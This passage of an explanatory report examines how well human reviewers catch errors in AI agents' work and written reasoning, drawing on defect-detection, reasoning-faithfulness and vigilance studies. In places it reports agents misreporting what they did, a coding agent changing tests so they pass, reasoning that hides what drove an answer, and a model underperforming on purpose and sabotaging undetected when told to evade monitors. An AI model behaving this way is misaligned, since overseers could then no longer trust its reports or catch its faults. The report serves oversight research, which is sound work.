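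Programmers with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Which defect people faced mattered even more. Nine of twelve people resolved a billing defect, but only one of twelve resolved a scheduling defect in which the code merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. Participants were highly confident on both tasks. An overall figure such as 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In other kinds of work, the size of an error also affects how often people catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had falsified.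 The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

### Checking, and checking the right thing

In the programming study, participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, for example by running the code, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Many defects still remained because much of this activity could not have exposed them.

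In the billing task, the code had to add up a gym member's approved charges and subtract refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. Consider four things a careful-looking person might do:

- Run the example that came with the task. It works, because the example doesn't expose the defect.
- Ask the agent to check its code. The agent may report that all is well.
- Test a cancelled charge. This is a sensible test of a real requirement, but the code handles cancellations correctly.
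- Test a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund. The total should be zero, and the code returns $40.

Only the refund test would give a different result if the code were right. All four look like diligent review to someone watching the person work or counting clicks.

Dissanayake and colleagues coded what participants did in each of the 71 tasks, which makes it possible to see where the defects slipped through:

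| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Did only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

The argument for a readable record assumes that reviewers look at the evidence, recognise the fault and act on it, and these counts measure how often each happened. Leaving aside the two defects that people fixed by another route, participants obtained revealing evidence in 35 of 71 tasks (49%). They recognised what it meant in 30 of those 35 (86%) and fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 (87%). By far the most common failure was not obtaining the evidence. The overall rate of catching defects is 39%, or 45% if recognising a defect counts as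 catching it.

An agent's record is somewhat different, because it may already contain the evidence of a fault. The shop owner whose agent refunded $90 twice could find the mistake by comparing the line about the earlier refund with the next step, without inventing a test. But the owner still had to know to look for earlier refunds. Checking that the three order numbers match, or that $40, $65 and $90 are the amounts charged, is equivalent to running the supplied example.

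People can get better at finding faults. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They went beyond the compulsory checks about as often as before (92% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second), but they more often checked the right requirement and interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement probably came from suspicion. One participant who had failed a task concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Most people who use an agent at work never get a report on the faults they missed, so the first-round figure of 28% is probably closer to ordinary conditions.

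A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and task order made no difference when the researchers pooled all the cases, so this evidence is tentative but worth following up.

### When people mainly want the task done

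In all of these experiments, people knew that judging the work was part of the job. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants worked with compromised agents, and their goal was instead to complete a task, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails. After each task, they reported whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in what the agent produced.

The study's higher headline figure, 8.6%, counts everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure". The lower one, 2.7%, counts only those who could also describe the problem correctly, about a third of the first group.

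As a catch rate, 2.7% is too strict, because a person can reject a bad result for good reasons without being able to explain how it went wrong. The 8.6% figure is too loose. It includes people who were unsure, had noticed something unrelated, or became suspicious only when the question prompted them. Every task contained an attack, so we also don't know how many people would have answered "unsure" about an honest agent. Some attacks left little for a user to see, which would lower the rate however careful people were.

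Both figures also describe only one of three groups, the one that saw a single disclaimer at the start. The rate of noticing something was 20% in the group that saw a constant reminder beside the agent's answers and 25% in the group that an alert interrupted. Li and colleagues present these rates as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of tasks. Each person did three tasks, and 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed something at least once. That is about twice the three groups' combined rate of 14.1%, which makes sense only if the combined rate counts tasks.

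Expertise helped people in the programming study but showed no sign of helping here. In the group with the single disclaimer, technical professionals noticed a problem 6.8% of the time and other users 9.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. One plausible explanation is that skill in Python does little to help people find faults unless they think to test the code.

Evidence from real work is scarce. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray facility in which one person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one set of agents. These rates aren't comparable with catch rates from laboratory studies, because the agents also corrected themselves and each other, often by reading code and logs, which left fewer errors for the person to catch. The person often contributed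 scientific judgement, recognising from the agents' plots when a result made no physical sense.

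## What readers understand from a model's written reasoning

The refund record contains one piece of written reasoning: "Three customers report a double charge. I should check the payments before refunding anything." The reasoning is easy to follow and contains no mistakes, but it gives a false impression of what happened next. The agent looked up the payments, then paid all three refunds as if the lookup had shown nothing unusual.

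A model's written reasoning can be judged on whether it is easy to follow, whether a reader can spot an error in it, and whether it reflects what drove the output, which researchers call being faithful. A text can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Many users never see a model's raw reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) excluded models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from their comparison because the companies supplied only summaries of the reasoning. The experiments below used reasoning from open models or text that researchers had prepared, so their readers had more information than most customers do.

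### Why long reasoning is hard to follow

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users a piece of a model's reasoning that contained errors and asked what made it hard to check. Several said it was too long and had no summary. Four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions because the model corrected itself, branched off or revised something it had written earlier.

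Length and backtracking each make the other harder for readers to handle, because checking a sentence requires knowing which earlier claims it depends on and whether the model has since withdrawn them. The same researchers labelled 13 pieces of reasoning sentence by sentence. The pieces averaged 156 sentences, about 90 of which made a checkable claim.

The nine users also read for different things. One judged the plan first, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Two colleagues could both report reviewing the same reasoning even though they had checked quite different parts of it.

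Someone who starts reading a model's reasoning halfway through can miss earlier statements of uncertainty. In one case from the study, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had to find how many at bats a certain New York Yankee had in 1977. It first gave some statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then later treated them as facts without confirming them.

Nine users described their difficulties in a survey. Another 16 people tried a tool that maps the reasoning and marks suspicious steps, and they rated it highly. The researchers did not measure how many errors people found with and without the tool, so this evidence helps explain why people struggle but doesn't show how much they miss.

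Shortening the text is only a partial solution, because brief reasoning may skip steps. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by giving weaker language models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measuring how often the weaker models could then reach the right answer. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens (word fragments), and ranked seventh of twelve for how much it helped. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. These rankings don't show what length suits a person, because small language models don't get bored by long text as people can.

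### Spotting an error in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on whether people notice mistakes. Each of 800 paid online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong.

Some people saw unaltered reasoning, and the others saw reasoning that the researchers had altered in one of three ways. An omission removed a step that the verdict depended on. A contradiction made one sentence conflict with an earlier one. A hallucination added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. In the refund example, an omission would leave out whether the shop had already returned any money, so the reasoning would go straight from the complaints to the refunds.

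Participants then answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" The table shows how many said yes. The last two columns split that number by whether the AI's verdict matched the answer in the collection of moral scenarios that the examples came from.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | d' | When the verdict matched | When it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
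| Contradiction | 69.0% | about 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | about 1.4 | 51% | 78% |
| Omission | 39.4% | about 0.7 | 31% | 48% |

Park and colleagues do not report d', the measure of how well people tell faulty items from sound ones, but it can be calculated from the overall rates by assuming a false alarm rate of 15.5% throughout. If a reader saw one clean and one faulty piece of reasoning side by side and had to pick the faulty one, a d' of 1.5 would correspond to choosing correctly about 86% of the time, and a d' of 0.7 to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

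Reluctance to object therefore doesn't fully explain why readers caught so few omissions, since everyone answered the same question and all the altered versions share the same false alarm rate. To catch omissions as often as they caught contradictions, these readers would have had to reject about 40% of the clean reasoning too.

Park and colleagues suggest that a missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail because it isn't on the page, so the reader has to know what should have been there. The programmers who missed silent defects had a similar problem, since most of them never ran the test that would have exposed the defect.

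Some of the missed omissions may not be failures. People often leave obvious premises unstated, and a reader who fills one in may reasonably answer that the reasoning has no "factual or logical error". The wording of the question could matter a lot. When the researchers gave the same task to AI models, the models caught 31% of omissions with a generic question and 79% with one that described the types of error, both with a 20% false alarm rate. When asked specifically about omissions, the models caught 90% but also flagged half of the clean reasoning. Nobody tried the different questions on people.

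Asking participants about errors probably raised the rate at which people caught them, since no one asks in ordinary use. Each participant also judged only one example, with a median time of 6.8 minutes, so they had no chance to tire of the task. But moral verdicts are contestable, and people may do better on subjects where a missing step plainly matters, such as whether somebody has already paid a refund.

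Omissions also appear to be the most common error in models' own reasoning, but how often they occur is unclear. The paper reports omissions in 56–68% of the reasoning it sampled from six models, yet gives an overall error rate of 23% for one set of samples. These figures would be consistent if 56–68% were the share of errors that were omissions.

### Agreement and tone

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), and people who trusted the system were less likely still (−0.45). These correlations don't show which came first. Participants answered the question about errors before they rated their agreement, so finding an error may have made them agree less with the verdict.

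The last two columns of the table are better evidence, because the researchers chose which verdict each person saw. When the verdict was the one most people would expect, readers caught 31% of omissions and wrongly objected to 4% of clean reasoning. When the verdict was the opposite, they caught 48% of omissions but wrongly objected to 27% of clean reasoning. The unexpected verdict made people more likely to object but no better at telling faulty reasoning from sound, since d' for omissions fell from about 1.3 to about 0.6.

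The d' values are imprecise because each cell contains only about 100 people, so the 4% represents about four of them. The 27% may not all be false alarms, because reasoning that ends in a verdict most people reject may well have a weak step, even if it passed the researchers' checks for the three kinds of error.

People reviewing an agent scrutinize its reasoning least when it leads to the conclusion they hoped for, as with the shop owner who wanted three refunds and got them. In the experiment, people who missed an error also rated the verdict and the system almost as highly as people who had seen reasoning without errors. Of those shown an omission, 27.5% both missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other errors.

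A confident tone had a smaller effect. The researchers reworded each piece of reasoning to sound confident (e.g. "it is evident that"), hedged (e.g. "might" and "perhaps") or neutral. Readers reported an error 40.5% of the time with the confident wording, 47.0% with the neutral and 50.4% with the hedged. Their agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues interpret this as confidence making readers check less carefully. But the percentages seem to include people who saw clean reasoning, because the average for the three kinds of error alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would be welcome. The effect was largest for omissions, where readers most needed to be careful. The effect also makes the baseball example more troubling, because the hedges that might have prompted a check had disappeared by the time the model reached its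 answer.

### Tracing which sentence led to which

A reader who finds no error may still want to know why the model acted as it did. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can work out which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one.

To establish the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence from a piece of reasoning, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off the randomness that normally varies a model's wording, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

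One problem was to find how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. After some preliminaries, the model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced this one:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
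- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would be tempted by B because it says that each sprint is 60 metres, but the model still wrote this without B, presumably because the problem says so.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 of these questions, with a bonus for high scores. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific or technical background. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

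The average combines very different scores for the two models that wrote the reasoning. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen3-32B's. A score below 25% suggests that something drew people toward the wrong sentences, and shared content, as in option B, is the most likely explanation.

The test uses an unusual standard for influence. A sentence counts as having no influence if the model could have got the same information elsewhere, so a person who picks B is marked wrong despite giving a sensible account of where the 60 metres came from. A sentence can also count as influential because it changes what the model writes next, even if the final answer stays the same. The problems were easy grade-school arithmetic, which the models always solved, so the experiment provides little evidence about which sentences affected the answer.

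In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how sentences in a model's reasoning affected its answer, using AI judges instead of people. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence suggesting an error in the setup made no difference. A later, very similar sentence suggesting an error in the coordinates of point A raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%.

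AI judges that read only the text had trouble identifying which steps were important. Even after the judges were trained on the task, the steps they rated most important were actually important only 8–16% of the time when the model's answer was correct, and 55–60% of the time when it was wrong. Chance would give about 2%. Since the trained judges struggled too, people may have found Levy and colleagues' questions difficult partly because the text lacked the information they needed.

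Levy and colleagues conclude that nobody should take written reasoning at face value. That is fair for explanations of why a model did something, but it doesn't mean people would miss a stated intention to cheat. If a coding agent writes, "The tests keep failing, so I'll change the tests instead of the code," a reader can object without knowing which earlier sentence prompted the plan.

The finding matters more when a reviewer's approval relies on a connection between steps. The shop owner might read that the agent planned to check the payments, see that it did check them, and assume that the refunds depended on what it found. That is an assumption about whether one step influenced another, which people judged very poorly.

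### Whether the reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that mattered. Du and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently left out such hints.

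In their own version of the test, they gave Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, and added a hint that the author was not. The model said the author was not in the wrong 95% of the time with the hint, compared with 37% without it. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. In most cases the hint seems to have settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint did not change the outcome.

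A step that doesn't change the probability can still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a capable model evaluating a logical expression. It would calculate each part correctly on every attempt, so no single step would change the probability, but the answer depends on all of them. The 15% therefore can't be read as the share of faithful responses.

Hints also reveal only the first of three kinds of unfaithfulness that Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. First, a model may justify an answer it has already settled on. Second, it may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't describe that computation. Third, it may encode information in its choice of words, which researchers look for by rewording the text and checking whether the model then does worse.

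No leading developer publishes results for all three, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently. That makes it impossible to give a single rate for how often current agents leave out what influenced them. Reviewers can't estimate the rate from the text either, because reasoning that omits the real cause may look complete.

### The case for reading it anyway

Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal a lot. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The case for it is strongest on hard tasks. A model can do only so much computation before it writes its next word, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate steps and use them. Du and colleagues cite two studies from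 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. In the hint experiments, by contrast, a model can repeat an expert's opinion without working anything out.

Later tests with automated monitors support this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has also said such a monitor, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

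The readers in those tests were language models, which can read every line of every run. People might do about as well on a short passage that openly states a bad intention, since they could point to the sentence that states it. But neither Park and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues asked people to find such a sentence, so there is no human catch rate to compare with the automated results.

### Whether it is becoming harder to read

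The opportunity to catch problems by reading a model's reasoning does look fragile. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and "less likely to include incriminating information". When testers instructed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

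Those tests show what Astra can do when told to hide something, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The company saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit is less reassuring because OpenAI also found, in a passage quoted by Davies and Bearman, that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no written reasoning at all "is greatly expanded".

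Other developers' results are mixed. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in its more powerful models. Gemini's case is a reason not to treat legibility as a measure of oversight, because a model's reasoning can stay readable while becoming less useful for catching misbehaviour.

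Roytburg and colleagues found that, across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less. The correlation was only −0.39, and there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and ranked first for how much its reasoning helped. Since the readers were again language models, the result is at most a hint that people will also get less help from the reasoning of more accurate models.

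Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misaligned agents. The report included "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because the original was too hard to read. If an interpretation leaves out a step, people who rely on it may miss the omission, since this is the kind of error that Park and colleagues' participants were worst at noticing.

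## Why attention fades and rare faults are missed

Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands less often late in a session than early on. Psychologists have studied this pattern since the 1940s, and they have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when the people are not tired. Both findings matter for people reviewing agents' work, because agents can work for hours and get most steps right.

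### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were trained and motivated, but according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one every second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. By Shalev's account, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

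Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low, but people who took a break recovered completely. Psychologists call the fall in detection over a session the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes Mackworth's decline as drastic, but the National Academies put it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline afterwards. Teichner's *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972) compared 37 later studies and found that nearly all of the decline happened within about 35 minutes. The decline was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and larger when people had to follow something moving, perhaps because their eyes got tired.

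Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He told some participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this had no effect. A telephone message encouraging people to try harder sharply improved performance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes that improvement to the interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. If that is right, a break will help reviewers more than a banner telling them to check carefully.

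Grier (2003) points out that people who do these tasks rate them as mentally demanding, whereas researchers used to attribute the decline in attention to having too little to do. Watching an agent for an hour without seeing a mistake may therefore be tiring as well as dull.

### Three explanations for the decline

When a reviewer sees commands ranging from harmless to catastrophic, the share they object to usually rises with the danger along an S-shaped curve, from near 0% to near 100%. The main explanations of the vigilance decrement predict different changes in that curve.

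| Change during the session | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls | Falls | Rises | Becomes less steep |
| Criterion becomes stricter | Falls | Falls | Moves toward more dangerous commands |
| Attention lapses more often and people approve by default | Falls | Falls | The top drops, so people miss even obvious dangers |

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that studies reporting only the catch rate can't separate these explanations. Adding the false alarm rate helps, but not enough. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley note in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that this provides only two numbers, while a full model has four unknowns: sensitivity, the criterion, how often attention lapses, and how often a person who isn't paying attention objects anyway.

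For a long time, the evidence seemed to favour lost sensitivity. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of these conditions, by an average of 0.73 on a standardised scale. In tasks where people had to compare a sight or sound with one they remembered, the predicted loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest.

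Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many apparent losses of sensitivity were illusions. People in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, so if they become more reluctant to report a signal, their catch rate drops while their false alarm rate barely changes. The calculated sensitivity, d', then falls even if they can still tell signals from noise equally well.

An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose a reviewer's true d' stays at 3 throughout a session, but the criterion rises from 1 in the first half to 2 in the second. The catch rate falls from 69% to 31%, and the true false alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.02%. With only 50 sound steps in each half, the researcher will probably see no false alarms in either. The usual correction replaces zero out of 50 with 1%, which gives a calculated d' of about 2.8 in the first half and 1.8 in the second,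 although the true value is still 3.

To get around this, Thomson and colleagues used a task that produced more false alarms. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, which were names of animals without four legs. When the researchers analyzed only the responses to four-legged animals and lures, they found that people became more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart.

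Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied sharply in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, arguing that the paper misinterpreted earlier research. The same five critics repeated the task with 130 people in a laboratory. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) reports that the original results held up with nonparametric and corrected measures. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature, and consider it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses in every situation.

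More recent studies have varied the strength of the signal to draw the whole S-shaped curve. McCarley and Yamani tested 99 young adults this way in 2021 and found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. But when another team applied the method to a large existing dataset, lapses better explained an apparent loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a test of 356 people under conditions chosen to encourage sensitivity losses, including a fast pace and visual noise. It found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, and against a loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task.

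The evidence now favours the other two explanations, though sensitivity may still decline in some demanding tasks. The studies that See and colleagues pooled date from 1980 to 1992, before researchers used methods that separate out lapses.

When reviewing an agent, someone with a somewhat stricter criterion for flagging actions lets borderline ones through but still stops a command that wipes the disk, while someone whose attention has lapsed approves both. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, so lapses seem the more natural explanation for its testers' results. Without a false alarm rate, though, we can't distinguish lapses from an extremely strict criterion.

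### How far the laboratory results apply

Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it and a finished record stays there indefinitely. Klein and Feltmate recount that the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detection doesn't decline when signals are lasting. The vigilance decrement should therefore be most relevant to people who watch an agent live. Approval prompts are less protected from it than they look, though, because a user who clicks quickly may leave a dangerous command on screen for only half a second.

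Records are also more complex than a clock face. In experiments that the National Academies describe, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources missed many signals from the start, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. Teichner also noted that complicated tasks tended to show less decline than simple ones. In one study, however, the performance of people who watched three displays at once began to decline from the first signal.

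Studies of tasks that require judgement, not just good eyesight, have had what Gyles and colleagues call "wildly inconsistent" results. In their own experiment, people saw four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds and judged whether the numbers came from the higher of two overlapping ranges. Between the first four minutes and the last four, attention lapsed more often, and people who weren't paying attention became less likely to respond. But participants also estimated the numbers more accurately, which partly offset these changes, and the overall effect on detection was modest. This task is closer to reviewing than the clock test is, but still very different from reading an agent's reasoning.

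Skill offers some protection against fading attention. The National Academies describe an experiment in which detection became automatic after several hundred practice trials, and performance then stayed stable throughout the session. Such practice might help reviewers catch a command that is always dangerous, but it is less likely to help with the duplicate refund, because "refund $90" is correct in one record and wrong in another. The wartime radar observers show that training and motivation aren't enough on their own.

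I expect reviewers to get somewhat worse during a long session, but time on task can't explain most of what they miss, as the early misses by Anthropic's testers showed.

### When targets are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This prevalence effect depends on how common the targets are, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long someone has been looking. A later study by Wolfe's group also found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners.

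Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises how people's searches usually change when targets are rare. They find a smaller share of the targets but also make fewer false alarms, which suggests they use a stricter criterion for deciding that something is a target. They also give up sooner when they haven't found anything. Giving up early is a particular problem with a long record, because a reviewer who stops at step 30 can't catch a fault at step 35, however obvious it is.

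People may miss some rare faults because they respond too fast. When people in experiments could correct their previous response, they caught many of their own mistakes, which raised doubts about whether rarity causes high miss rates in general. Those doubts are reasonable for quick laboratory searches, and probably for approval prompts that people dismiss by reflex. An undo button would help with those prompts if the action is reversible.

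Hasty key presses seem less likely to explain missed cancers. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* cites miss rates of around 20% or 30% in breast cancer screening and suggests that about half of those misses may be due to rarity. The estimate is rough, but it concerns skilled people doing the work they trained for. The article adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so radiologists can't overcome it just by reminding themselves that the search is important.

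Extremely rare targets are difficult to study because researchers need so many judgements. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, measuring a catch rate from 100 faults takes 100,000 judgements. At eight seconds each, the time Yan's participants took per decision, that is about 220 hours of reviewing. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs avoided this problem by using data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

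Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because players had less practice with the rarest items and some of those items may have been harder to recognise. The finding still matters because players seemed to respond to how common each kind of item was, not just to how often bags contained something illegal. Mammography is similar. About 0.5% of cases involve cancer, but a particular sign of cancer may appear in fewer than 0.05%. Someone reviewing an agent may get good at catching failed tests, which happen every day, and still miss the one time in a thousand that the agent issues a refund the shop has already paid.

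Part of the vigilance decrement may be people adjusting to how rare signals are, rather than losing attention. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies, which found that people often start out expecting more signals than there are. As they learn the true rate, they respond less often. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes a "vicious circle" in which a person who misses a signal counts it as a non-signal, concludes that signals are even rarer, becomes more reluctant to respond, and misses more. Users who never learn what they missed are prone to this.

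Researchers have tried to counter this through training, with results that seem to conflict. According to the National Academies, people who trained with frequent signals later did better than those who trained with rare ones, however often signals appeared in the test. Gawron reports that newly trained operators' performance declined less if signals had been rare during training. Both could be true, because people used to frequent signals may start at a higher level and so have further to fall. Feedback on misses and false alarms also reduces the decline, but someone has to know where the faults are, for example because they planted them.

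Rarity can also make people flag more cases. Cox contrasts the prevalence effect with "prevalence-induced concept change", in which people widen their idea of a target as clear cases become scarce. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous action might start objecting to mildly untidy ones. This seems more likely with fuzzy categories such as "risky" than with definite ones such as "deletes the customer database".

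Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's isolates the effect of time on task or of how rare faults are. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) varied a tool's failure rate from 20% down to 0.01%, but its subjects were three language models. Random sampling produced no failures at the three lowest rates, so Mao had to insert them deliberately. The same experiment with human reviewers would also need inserted failures.

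### Why objecting looks unreasonable

Reviewers who let rare faults through may be responding sensibly to the odds. Signal detection theory includes a formula for the best point at which to object, which Gawron sets out. Leaving aside any separate reward for correct decisions, it is

β = (share of sound steps / share of faulty steps) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty step as from a sound one. With the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, the best criterion is

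c = ln(β) / d'.

Suppose that one step in 1,000 is faulty, that a false alarm and a miss cost the same, and that the reviewer has a d' of 1.5. This is about what people achieved with the original display in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The calculation is then:

- β = 999 / 1 = 999.
- c = ln(999) / 1.5 ≈ 6.9 / 1.5 ≈ 4.6.
- Catch rate = Φ(d'/2 − c) = Φ(0.75 − 4.6) = Φ(−3.85) ≈ 0.006%.

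Φ reverses z and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The reviewer therefore catches about one fault in 17,000. Objecting this rarely is the most accurate policy available, because a reviewer who approves everything is already right 99.9% of the time. The reviewer's ability to recognise faults is so modest that nearly every objection would be a mistake.

Now suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The two ratios almost cancel, so β is about 1 and c is about 0. The reviewer catches Φ(0.75), or 77%, of the faults and wrongly stops Φ(−0.75), or 23%, of the sound steps. That is about 290 false alarms for each fault caught. A company might accept this for bank transfers, but few people would keep using a coding agent that they had to stop at every fourth or fifth step.

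Claude Code's users turn down about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 who refused 3% of sound steps would catch about 35% of faulty ones. To catch more faulty steps without refusing more sound ones, the reviewer would have to get better at telling them apart.

False alarms and misses also look different to the reviewer than to everyone else. A false alarm delays the reviewer's own work immediately, while a miss may surface weeks later, in another department, or never. An employer who thinks a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm may therefore be relying on people whose own experience suggests that the two are about equally bad.

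The formula explains why rarity pushes people toward approving, but it doesn't predict exactly how far they go. Players of the baggage game still found 27% of the rarest items, far more than the accuracy-maximising policy would find with a d' of 1.5. They may have been better at recognising the items, valued finding them more, or adjusted too little to their rarity.

### A more reliable agent

An agent's mistakes are harder for a reviewer to detect when there are fewer of them. The table shows results for a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 who follows the formula, with a miss treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Each row covers 100,000 steps.

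| Faulty steps | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faults that get through | Sound steps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 23% | About 225 of 1,000 | About 22,600 |
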